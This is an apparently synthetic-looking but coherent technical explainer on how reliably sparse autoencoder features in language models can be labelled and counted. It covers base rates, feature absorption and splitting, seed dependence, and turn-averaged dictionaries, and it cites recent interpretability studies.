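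Detection is much harder to pass when the negatives are sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, as in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025). For the voting feature, one such negative would be a sentence about tax policy, which the label "politics" would wrongly include. The paper reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings, and that close negatives expose biases in existing labelling methods. It also improves labels by giving them separate components and refining them step by step with a tree-shaped search.

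A feature may be of little interest even if its label scores well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports automatic interpretability scores of 0.87 for random baselines and 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature fires, but it gives little evidence that training has found a concept the model uses.

### Base rates and the strongest activations

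Suppose a feature fires on 90% of texts about democracy and on 1% of all other texts. In a contrast set with 100 texts of each kind, it fires on 90 texts about democracy and one other, so it is right 99% of the time it fires. But most ordinary text has nothing to do with democracy. If 0.5% of texts are about it, a collection of 100,000 has 500 texts about democracy and 99,500 others. The feature fires on 450 texts about democracy and 995 texts about something else, so it is right only about 31% of the time:

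P(democracy | fires) = (0.9 × 0.005) / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995) ≈ 0.31

For 90% of the texts it fires on to be about democracy, the feature could fire on no more than about one in 2,000 of the other texts. A small detection test cannot establish a rate that low. With 100 random negatives, a feature that fires on 1% of them has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms. A researcher would need about 6,000 negatives without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000. Reading a random sample of the texts on which the feature fired takes much less work. If the feature fired on 1% of the other texts, only about 16 of 50 sampled texts would be about democracy, which a reader would easily notice.

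A label based on a feature's top 20 passages can look perfect even if most of the texts on which the feature fires don't fit the label. Suppose a feature labeled "democracy" fires above some cutoff on 45% of texts about democracy and 0.05% of others. In a collection of 100,000 texts, 500 of them about democracy, that gives 225 correct texts and about 50 wrong ones, so 82% of the texts above the cutoff fit the label. At a still higher cutoff, there may be no wrong ones.

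A researcher can apply such a cutoff when using the feature, but here it would lose half of the democracy texts the feature found. Weak activations are not always errors, since a passing mention of an election in a football report may rightly produce one. A researcher has to read the passages to tell whether the concept is faintly present or the feature is responding to something else, like the words "Ideas" and "Ideally", which activate GPT-2's ideology feature.

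Features with several meanings cause a similar problem. If a second meaning accounts for 5% of a feature's activations, 20 randomly chosen passages will contain no example of it 36% of the time. If it produces only weak activations, the 20 passages with the strongest activations will never contain one.

### Tests for a careful reader

A researcher can test a label such as "democracy" in an afternoon by running a few dozen sentences through a tool that shows the feature's activations.

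The most informative test separates the concept from its vocabulary, as in the grid of presidents and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply similar tests to features that supposedly represent reasoning in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They have a language model look for counterexamples, and they insert words typical of reasoning into other text to see whether the words alone activate the feature. One could test a democracy feature the same way by adding "democratic" to a recipe.

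A theoretical analysis gives a reason to expect features that follow words rather than concepts: training for sparsity can favour patterns that stay the same from case to case over patterns that vary. For example, the word "democracy" is much the same everywhere, while descriptions of democracy that don't use the word have little wording in common.

Translating the sentences also changes the words while keeping the meaning. The "living room" feature failed this test. A failure is less clear evidence than a success, because the dictionary may have a separate feature for democracy in French text, or the model may handle the language poorly.

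Passages near the feature's median activation are worth reading first because they are more typical than the top-activating ones. If the label fits most of them, it probably describes the feature's ordinary behaviour. If it fits only the top-activating passages, the researcher needs a narrower label or an activation cutoff.

Someone who has not seen the label should read the passages too. In the case study by Kim and colleagues, one of three experts read the suggested labels before the passages and later reversed three judgements. One label suggested the idea of something "missing". The expert found few matches and rejected it, then noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed that idea. The two experts who read the passages first did not have this problem. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from three people, but reading the passages first takes no extra work.

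Software can do part of this checking. SAGE, a system by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), proposes several labels for a feature, tests each one with experiments and revises the labels based on the results. But a language model still designs the tests and judges the results, so it is still worth testing a label on a few sentences of your own.

### How often labels fail

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for 300 features at each of two layers in Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each label, a language model wrote ten sentences meant to strongly activate the feature. A sentence succeeded if it reached half of the feature's highest activation stored on Neuronpedia. With Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, between 16% and 38% of sentences succeeded, depending on the layer.

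A label could correctly describe a feature's weaker activations and still fail a test that requires half the maximum activation, but many labels also fail an easier test. In this test, a model wrote five sentences to fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, only 49% of the default labels passed.

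A label can misdescribe what activates a feature. The default label of one feature in Gemma 2 9B concerned "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", which is too broad, because the feature responds to the programming language Dart. A sentence about an HTML button, written from that label, gave an activation of zero, while a sentence about Dart reached 135.54, well above the stored maximum of about 81. In Llama, GPT-5 had labelled a feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", a grammatical pattern that the passages that activate it happen to share, but the feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

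Broad labels also make different features look alike. He and colleagues compared 2,000 Llama features and examined the 10% of pairs whose decoder directions were least similar. Of these pairs, 15.92% were also among the 10% with the most similar default labels, compared with about 10% expected if labels had no relation to directions. Someone searching Neuronpedia by label may therefore find a dozen features that have nearly the same description but do quite different things.

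Stronger labelling models produce much better labels. At layer 15 of Llama, using labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the success rate of the generated sentences from 34% to 56%. SAEExplainer, the researchers' own system, reached 58%. It proposes several labels for a feature, has another model write texts from each label, and measures how strongly those texts activate the feature. It then learns to prefer labels whose texts activate the feature strongly.

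Three human annotators also judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a label without knowing its source and chose which of two passages with similar meanings activated the feature. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average. Annotators averaged 31.00 with the default labels, 40.67 with Claude's and 43.67 with SAEExplainer's. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the default labels were useful for about a quarter of the features and SAEExplainer's for about three quarters. The sample is small, and the system's developers ran the test, but the results agree with the automatic scores.

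Some features get bad labels because they have no common pattern to describe, not because the labelling model is bad. Kim and colleagues tried to tell these two cases apart for all 16,384 features of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three researchers with experience in interpretability spent about two hours each judging features, using the passages, three labels and nine scores. A classifier trained on their judgements then sorted the remaining features.

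By this method, 45% to 51% of features had a good label, depending on the expert. Most of the others were "noisy", meaning that they fired on passages with nothing in common. However, each expert settled the final category of only about 100 features by hand, and the classifiers categorized the rest. Of the features judged by hand, 18% to 24% were noisy, compared with 43% to 47% of all features. Both figures could be right, because the hand-judged features were not a random sample, but the classifiers did badly when the researchers checked them.

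For that check, one author judged 233 features again over about eight hours, with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' judgements agreed with this reference set fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect agreement. The classifiers' judgements scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set is one person's opinion, and the experts disagreed with each other mainly about how strict to be with noisy features. The study is therefore better evidence that many features are noisy than it is for any exact percentage.

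The paper also tested a rule that used the automatic scores without human judgement. The rule accepted 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained, partly because its cutoff was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing gives. The experts recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features, but also rejected more of the good labels than the rule did.

Some errors can't be found by checking one label, even an accurate one. One expert compared a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with another that fired on "state". Each label was reasonable by itself, but the first feature failed to fire on "state" solely because the second feature already covered it.

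### Labels from outputs and weights

All these scores concern the text that activates a feature, although EleutherAI also shows its labelling model the tokens that the feature promotes. An output-based label describes how the feature changes the model's predictions. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature would get the label "apostrophes" from its inputs and something like "the letter s" from its outputs, and both would be correct.

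He and colleagues also scored labels on outputs. They amplified a feature while the model generated text, did the same with two random features, and asked a language model which of the three sets of text fitted the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The default labels, which describe inputs, led to the correct choice for 57% to 69% of features at five of the six layers, and for 33% at the sixth, layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B. These labels therefore often describe outputs too, but at that layer they were no better than guessing. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that scoring labels by the effects of an intervention can explain features that the other methods miss.

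Liu and Deng (2026) interpret features from their weights, without any text, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They multiply a feature's encoder weights by the model's vectors for individual words to find which tokens should activate it. They interpret the feature's effect on output from the tokens it promotes. They call a feature semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and a few of them dominate.

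In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features passed this test on the output side, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. The share depends on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds, so the pattern across layers matters more than the figure. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers have clear input tokens but meaningless promoted tokens. The reverse is true in late layers, and over half of features pass on the output side at the last layer. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% pass on either side. Gemma uses the same word vectors for input and output while Llama uses different ones, which probably explains the difference between the models.

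The democracy feature at layer 14 of Llama promotes fragments such as "anism". These fragments are weak evidence for or against its label, because few features near the middle of the network have sensible promoted tokens. Comparing promoted tokens with a label is more useful at layer 22, where more features have sensible ones.

Liu and Deng checked their output readings by ablation. They removed 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and measured the effect on the feature's top token. They compared this with the effect of removing a matched feature without coherent promoted tokens. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change in the token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the matched features. Since these were again the strongest activations, a typical activation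 may have a smaller effect.

They also found features whose main effect is to redirect attention in the next layer, so that a token attends to different words or receives more attention from later tokens. A list of tokens cannot describe such a feature. A label based on the passages where it fires might correctly name their topic but leave out what the feature does.

### Describing a direction in words

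Another approach asks a language model to describe the feature's direction without using the passages. In the simplest version, researchers insert the decoder direction in place of a word's vector and ask the model what the word means. The answer depends heavily on the strength of the inserted vector, and at the wrong strength it can be vague or invented. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *SAEVerbalizer* that after they train a model's later layers for this task, it can describe features it has not seen, including those from separately trained dictionaries and, with a small adapter, from other language models.

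Direct descriptions are quick to produce but still need checking. He and colleagues tested Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. At all six layers, sentences written from the Oracles' descriptions activated the features less often than those written from Neuronpedia's default labels. The Oracles were not designed specifically for sparse autoencoder features, so this result may underestimate the approach.

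SAEExplainer also starts from the decoder direction. In its first training stage, it learned to imitate default Neuronpedia labels, and its labels at layer 15 of Llama were worse on every score than those from later stages. One round of training on measured activations raised the share of labels that passed the easier sentence test by 20 percentage points. But training for strong activations can also make labels too narrow. When the system chose from ten candidate labels instead of two, the generated sentences activated the features more often, but the labels described the features' effects on the output less accurately.

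## Concepts spread over several features or missing from the dictionary

Suppose a researcher estimates how many passages in a collection are about democracy by counting those on which a democracy feature fires. The count can be far too low even if the feature's label is correct, in the sense that every passage counted is about democracy. Reading the counted passages would reveal any that aren't about democracy, but not the passages about democracy that the feature missed.

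Many misses result from how sparse autoencoders are trained. L1 and TopK both keep activations sparse, so training favours features that reconstruct the model's activations equally well with less activation or fewer active features, even if they don't match the concepts a person would use.

### How sparsity divides and merges concepts

In a small dictionary, one feature may cover all punctuation. The vector for a comma has a part p that it shares with other punctuation marks and a part c of its own. The general feature rebuilds only p, so rebuilding c takes a second feature. A single feature with the direction p + c would rebuild the whole vector. A dictionary large enough to have one such feature each for commas, full stops and question marks no longer needs the general feature. This is called feature splitting, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares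 and Ling, 2026) illustrates it with the same example.

The concept of democracy could be split across separate features for elections, voting rights and parliaments. Counting only one of these features would undercount democracy, and adding up their counts could overcount it, because one passage can activate several of them.

Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a token, where the correct answer is always known. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, they found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They treated an added feature as another part of the concept if it raised the F1 score, which reflects both misses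 and false alarms, by more than 0.03.

**Feature absorption** is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists but fails to fire on some examples of its concept. In an invented example, a dictionary has a democracy feature with direction g and an ancient Greece feature with direction h, both of length 1 and perpendicular. In the dictionary's training text, ancient Greece comes up almost only in discussions of democracy, so the vector for "Athens" is usually g + h. If both features fire with an activation of 1, they rebuild this vector exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. But if the Greece feature's direction changes to (g + h)/√2, it alone can rebuild the vector with an activation of √2 and a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Under TopK, the change frees one of the k places for another feature. The democracy feature then stops firing on Athens but still fires on Congress and Swiss referendums.

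Suppose someone uses this feature to compare 1,000 newspaper passages about democracy, 20 of them about Athens, with 1,000 textbook passages about democracy, 600 of them about Athens. The feature fires on 980 newspaper passages and 400 textbook passages. The textbooks seem to have less than half as many passages about democracy as the newspapers, although both have 1,000.

Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation with four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four features recovered all of them perfectly. When one direction was changed to occur only together with a more common one, the feature for the common direction stopped activating in exactly the cases where both occurred, and the feature for the rarer direction came to represent the sum of both. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this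 setting. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that both L1 and TopK training favour absorption.

In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a layer 3 feature that fires on tokens starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature for variants of "short" fires instead. The "short" feature points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general feature does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

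Sparsity also encourages **composite features**, which merge two concepts even if neither implies the other. Martin-Linares and Ling give the example of colour and shape. If red things are often triangles, one "red triangle" feature is sparser than a "red" feature and a "triangle" feature firing together, as in the Athens example. Similarly, a dictionary trained on American news might have a feature for American elections but none for elections in general. If a language model labelled that feature "elections", the label would fit every passage on which it fired, but using the feature to count passages about elections would miss those about elections in India. Chanin and colleagues cite work in which a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of a first, split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

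### Finding the gaps with a probe

A probe for the same concept can reveal absorption, because it doesn't have to save on active features. The method of Chanin and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a probe for the concept on the residual stream.
2. Find the feature that best matches the concept, or all the parts if the concept has split.
3. Collect the cases that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these features are silent.
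4. Look for another active feature whose decoder direction points partly along the probe's direction, and ablate it to see whether the model was relying on it.

The absorption rate is the number of cases where one such feature clearly has the largest effect, divided by the number of positive cases that the probe gets right. This probably underestimates the problem, since it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature fires only weakly. Ablation also stops being informative after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to a later token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) describes a newer version of the test from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. This version replaces ablation with a direct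 measure of how much each feature contributes to the probe's score, so it works at every layer.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Jin and colleagues, using SAEBench on dictionaries of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, measured an average absorption rate of 0.19 over five training runs of a common design. Absorption is therefore common, but these figures all concern first letters and don't measure how often it affects a concept such as democracy, which has much less definite boundaries.

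The democracy probe can also be wrong. If most of the Greek texts in its training set were about democracy, it may respond to any mention of Greece, including a description of a temple. It would then be correct for the democracy feature not to activate on that passage. Someone has to read the passages on which the probe and the feature disagree before counting them as misses.

A concept may be present even if its feature does not fire. If a democracy feature never fires on a text, a researcher can report that it didn't fire, but they should read the text before claiming that it is not about democracy. To claim that the model did not represent democracy while processing the text, they need at least a probe that is known to work on that kind of text and also finds nothing.

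### Different seeds, different dictionaries

A dictionary may also lack a feature by chance. A random seed sets the weights' starting values before training, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests how much the seed matters. Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then used an algorithm to pair features across the two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

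Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. The shared fraction was smaller for larger dictionaries, rose with longer training, and was higher for L1 dictionaries than for TopK ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on its residual stream. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the others, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. This figure may be higher partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the criterion was easier, since they compared only decoder directions.

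The features that rarely reappeared fired less than half as often as the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also had less effect on the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. Their automatic labels mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features, so many of the less stable features seem to respond to spelling. A stable feature is therefore a better candidate for a concept such as democracy, but the feature for a narrow concept could still depend on the seed.

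Some of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one dictionary were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had an average similarity to it of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words.

A claim that Llama "has" a voting-rights feature is therefore a claim about one dictionary. Finding the feature there is some evidence that the model's activity contains the information, but failing to find it is little evidence that the information is missing, since another seed might have produced the feature. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed, so finding similar features at neighbouring layers does not show that they would also appear with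 a different seed.

Comparing the number of features is even riskier. Suppose one model's dictionary has 30 features about democracy and another model's has 20. The first dictionary may be larger or sparser and split democracy more finely, or its training text may contain more politics. Even with identical settings, retraining could change both numbers. To show that the models differ, a researcher would need to train several dictionaries for each model, matched in size, sparsity and training text. The difference between models would then have to clearly exceed the difference between seeds. Barez and colleagues make the same point about comparing types of sparse autoencoder, and say that few published comparisons have checked for this. The point applies equally to counts of political features in Llama and Gemma.

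### Features from a model that has learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders can produce features with plausible automatic labels even when trained on the activity of transformers with random weights, according to a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues that Gerasimov and colleagues cite. These transformers have had no training, so they cannot have learned anything about democracy.

Even an untrained model gives each token its own vector, and some of the difference between tokens probably survives the random layers. A dictionary could therefore learn a feature that fires whenever the word "democracy" appears. A language model would accurately label it "mentions of democracy", but the feature would reflect a pattern in the text, since the untrained model has learned nothing.

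An interpretable feature is weak evidence that a model has learned the concept in its label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* supports this, since its random baselines also had high interpretability scores. One useful control is to train the same kind of dictionary on a copy of the model with random weights. If a similar democracy feature appears there, we need better evidence that the trained model has learned the concept, such as its feature firing on descriptions of democracy that use none of the usual vocabulary. An untrained model has no obvious way to group such descriptions together.

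### Curved and graded concepts

Some concepts may not have a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) plotted the activity of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 for sentences that differed mainly in one variable, such as age, temperature, colour or the day of the week. The points lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds, with similar values close together. Moving the model's activity from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday also changed its predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

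Days of the week form a loop. If a day lies at angle θ on a circle, a feature pointing to angle φ responds to it in proportion to cos(θ − φ). A feature that points to Wednesday therefore responds equally to Tuesday and Thursday. No single direction can identify every day, because a position on a circle takes two coordinates.

A sparse autoencoder can represent such a curve in different ways. In the neatest, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of features fires for every point, and their relative strengths give the position. In tiling, each feature covers one stretch of the curve, so one might fire around midweek and another at the weekend. The researchers mostly found a mixture they call dilution, in which many overlapping features fire, some much more specific than others.

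Tiling would matter for a graded concept such as narrativity. If one feature fired on slightly narrative texts, another on moderately narrative ones and a third on full stories, each could have an accurate label, but the first two would stop firing as narrativity increased. A search for features that rise steadily with the narrativity score would probably miss both. This example is hypothetical, and the variables Bhalla and colleagues plotted are much more orderly than narrativity or democracy. They also call the word "manifold" partly a hope, because it is unclear whether real activity fits the strict mathematical definition.

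Curved concepts might also explain some of the differences between seeds, because features can tile the same curve in many equally good ways. Gerasimov and colleagues offer evidence for a similar idea. They found that the features that rarely reappeared individually still occupied much the same region of the residual stream in every dictionary, as if each dictionary had divided that region differently.

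*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when one feature could be enough to identify a concept, using dictionaries in which a feature fires whenever its own score is above zero. Such a feature divides the space with one flat boundary. If politicians were arranged on a line from left to right, one boundary could separate the left from everyone else, but not the moderates, who have people on both sides. Two features could identify the moderates if one fired on everyone except the far left, the other fired on everyone except the far right, and the researcher counted only cases where both fired. Requiring every feature to fire doesn't work for the concept "far left or far right", because any group of features that all fire at both ends must also all fire on the moderates in between. The researcher would have to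 count cases where either of two features fires. These results show what a dictionary could represent, but training may not find the necessary features.

### Better dictionaries

**Matryoshka dictionaries** are trained to reconstruct the model's activity first with a small set of features, then with larger and larger sets that contain it. The first features have to be broad because the smallest set must work without the specialised features added later. For example, a democracy feature in the smallest set has to activate for Athens too, because a later ancient Greece feature isn't yet available to cover it.

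Jin and colleagues propose **consistency training**, or C²R, which treats a feature's activations across a batch of tokens as a vector and adds a penalty based on the lengths of these vectors for pairs of features with similar directions. In the invented example, suppose a batch has 100 tokens about democracy elsewhere and 10 about Athens. Without absorption, the lengths for the two features add up to √110 + √10, or about 13.7. With absorption, they add up to √100 + √20, or about 14.5. Absorption therefore increases the penalty, whereas it reduces the penalty when training considers each token separately. This advantage depends on the general concept also being common elsewhere. A condition of this kind held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they examined.

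They compared both methods with Batch TopK, a version of TopK that applies its limit on active features across a whole batch, and with OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions. The table gives averages over five seeds for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Dictionary | Absorption rate | Features per first letter | Overlap between features | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
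| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

Overlap is the average similarity between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour's. The last column measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the model's real activity, where 1 is perfect.

Matryoshka training removed about four fifths of the absorption. Jin and colleagues object that it harms reconstruction, though the loss on this measure is only 0.0024. C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption with no loss on the same measure, but its lead over OrtSAE on absorption is within the variation between seeds. C²R may also suppress features that have similar directions but represent different concepts. All four dictionaries had automatic interpretability scores of 0.93, so good labels do not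 show that a dictionary is free of absorption.

A **hierarchical dictionary** builds the relation between general and specific concepts into its structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general feature its own small sparse autoencoder of more specific features, which runs only when the general feature is active. For example, one general feature covers marriage, with specific features for divorce and engagement. The paper reports better reconstruction than a standard TopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, with little extra computation. But each specific feature belongs to only one general feature, so a feature for Athens under "ancient Greece" would not guarantee that a democracy feature fires too.

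None of these designs makes dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn the same features. To find features that recur, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed duplicates and used those that reappeared most often to start a new dictionary. After brief further training, it reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary, but the method requires training several dictionaries first. Martin-Linares and Ling repeatedly retrained a Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 features, each time keeping the encoder weights of the features that contributed most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds, 197 features had been selected in both of the last two. Reusing them improved several SAEBench scores, but so few features are unlikely to cover most of the concepts a researcher might want to study.

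### Reading features in groups

Researchers who have to use an existing dictionary can read several features together. For a split concept, they can count a passage once if any of the parts fires. For absorption, they can add the specific features found by the probe comparison, such as the ancient Greece feature. For a curved concept, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of features that tend to fire together or to avoid each other. In synthetic data, this method recovered the original curves without labels, and in a language model it found known curves and new ones. Similarity between decoder directions was not always enough to identify the groups. Bhalla and colleagues still consider their method unreliable, because some features respond to several unrelated things.

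Larger groups of features miss fewer relevant texts but select more irrelevant ones. If ten features each fire wrongly on 0.1% of the texts that aren't about democracy, the group can fire wrongly on up to 1% of them. Few texts are about democracy, so most of the texts the group selects could be about something else. Adding the ancient Greece feature would recover the passages about Athens, but also add any passages about temples on which it fires. The group therefore needs its own check on a random sample of the texts it selects.

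## Following features through generated text

To describe a whole answer as formal or about democracy, for example, researchers have to choose which model's activity to record and how to combine hundreds of token activations into one number. Either choice can change the result.

### Writer and reader models

One option is to record features in the model that writes the answer. This requires access to the model's activations and a dictionary trained on them. The model chooses each token using the activations at the previous token. If it has written "Athens was a" and continues with "democracy", it chose that word using the activations at "a". If a democracy feature fires on the word "democracy", it does so after the model has chosen the word.

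The other option is to pass the finished text through a separate reader model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with a dictionary of 65,536 features at layer 50, even for texts by GPT-5 or Grok-4. This works for models whose internals are secret, and it measures every text with the same features. But the activations come from the reader, so they describe the text and are not evidence of what happened inside the model that wrote it. Llama's democracy feature would fire just as strongly on an answer by GPT-5 as on the same words typed by a person.

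Researchers can also save a model's text and record the features later by running the model on it again. With the same prompt and tokens, the activations will match the original ones apart from small rounding differences, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Researchers do have to keep the prompt. Without the question, an answer that begins "Yes, because the losers accept the result" could be about a football league, so its features might differ.

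### From token activations to one score

In an invented example, a researcher follows a democracy feature through two answers of 200 tokens each. Answer A explains how to renew a passport and mentions an election in one sentence. The feature fires on five tokens, with activations of 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4. Answer B describes villagers voting on where to dig a well, and the feature fires on 40 tokens, with an activation of 1.5 on each.

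| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
| Maximum activation | 12 | 1.5 | A |
| Share of tokens with any activation | 2.5% | 20% | B |
| Share of tokens with an activation above 2 | 2.5% | 0% | A |

The maximum is useful for checking whether an answer mentions democracy anywhere, and the share of active tokens for measuring how much of the answer concerns it. The mean combines how strongly the feature activates with how many tokens it activates on, so an answer with a single activation of 60 would have the same mean as answer B. Researchers should choose a score before seeing the results, because trying all four increases the risk of chance findings.

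Differences in length can distort comparisons between answers, as they can in a contrast set. A feature has more chances to fire by accident in a longer answer, and averaging its activation over the whole answer can hide a strong response to one relevant paragraph. Using only the first 200 tokens of each answer avoids both problems but ignores everything that comes later.

An answer can also score highly because it echoes the prompt. A model asked why democracy matters may begin "Democracy matters because", and a democracy feature will fire on the first word whatever follows. Excluding the prompt's tokens doesn't help, because this word is part of the answer. In the model that wrote the answer, attention can also carry information about the prompt into the answer's neutral words. Researchers can compare answers to the same prompt, so that each model has the same words to repeat, and then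 check whether a difference remains after they remove the sentences that restate the question.

Some features are active on almost every input. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, recorded the strongest features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of a prompt. When the prompt asked for a lowercase answer, the top five included features labelled as related to API requests, programming concepts and health terminology. The same three were in the top five without that instruction, and they appeared again for prompts that asked for uppercase or for particular words.

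The API and programming features were also among the strongest when the prompt asked for JSON, a data format that programmers use. Someone who looked only at those prompts would probably have thought the two labels were a sensible finding. Xie removed features that were also among the strongest without the instruction, which left three features with labels about JSON. For prompts that asked for particular words, the strongest features were nearly the same with and without the instruction, so this method found no distinctive feature.

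Xie measured these activations before the model had written anything, but ranking features by their mean over an answer would have the same problem. Removing every feature that appears on both lists is crude because it discards a feature even if the instruction doubles its activation. Subtracting a baseline keeps that information. For example, a feature that averages 0.90 on answers about democracy and 0.88 on answers about cooking is probably background. A feature that rises from 0.02 on cooking to 0.10 on democracy is more interesting, although its activations are much smaller.

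### Style and turn-averaged dictionaries

Style is harder to follow than subject. Readers can tell a formal letter from a chatty one without pointing to any single word, because sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation each contribute a little. Token-level dictionaries still have some features for style. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a feature-based search for "model stuck in repetitive loop" returned a text that repeated itself, while the same search with ordinary text embeddings, which represent a text's overall meaning as a vector, returned a text about repetition.

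But a property that is weak on every token can be missed when word-specific features score higher. Suppose formality scores 0.3 on each of an answer's 200 tokens, while enough word-specific features score around 5 to fill all k places on every token. A formality feature would never fire, so its average activation would be zero. Averaging the model's vectors before encoding them reverses the ranking, because a word feature that scores 5 on one token contributes only 5/200, or 0.025, to the average, while formality still contributes 0.3.

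Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a dictionary on such averages. A turn is one message in a conversation. For a turn of n tokens with residual-stream vectors x_1 to x_n, the input to the sparse autoencoder is

x̄ = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n

The rest of the design is unchanged. The researchers used layer 19 of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open chat model, and about 1.58 million assistant turns from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The dictionary has 32,768 features, with about 128 active per turn. For comparison, they trained a token-level dictionary of the same size on the same conversations.

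An existing token-level dictionary reconstructs averages much less accurately than the turn-averaged dictionary does, with an error of 0.355 compared with 0.097, measured relative to the size of the original vectors. But the turn-averaged dictionary is useless on single tokens, where its error of 1.799 is worse than reconstructing every vector as zero.

In one example, the model wrote that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, although the correct answer is 88. The active turn-averaged features included one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The token-level features were about digits and arithmetic, and none were about errors. For a breathless sentence about neurons, the turn-averaged features included one for enthusiastic technical explanation, while the closest token-level feature was for energetic speech by a character.

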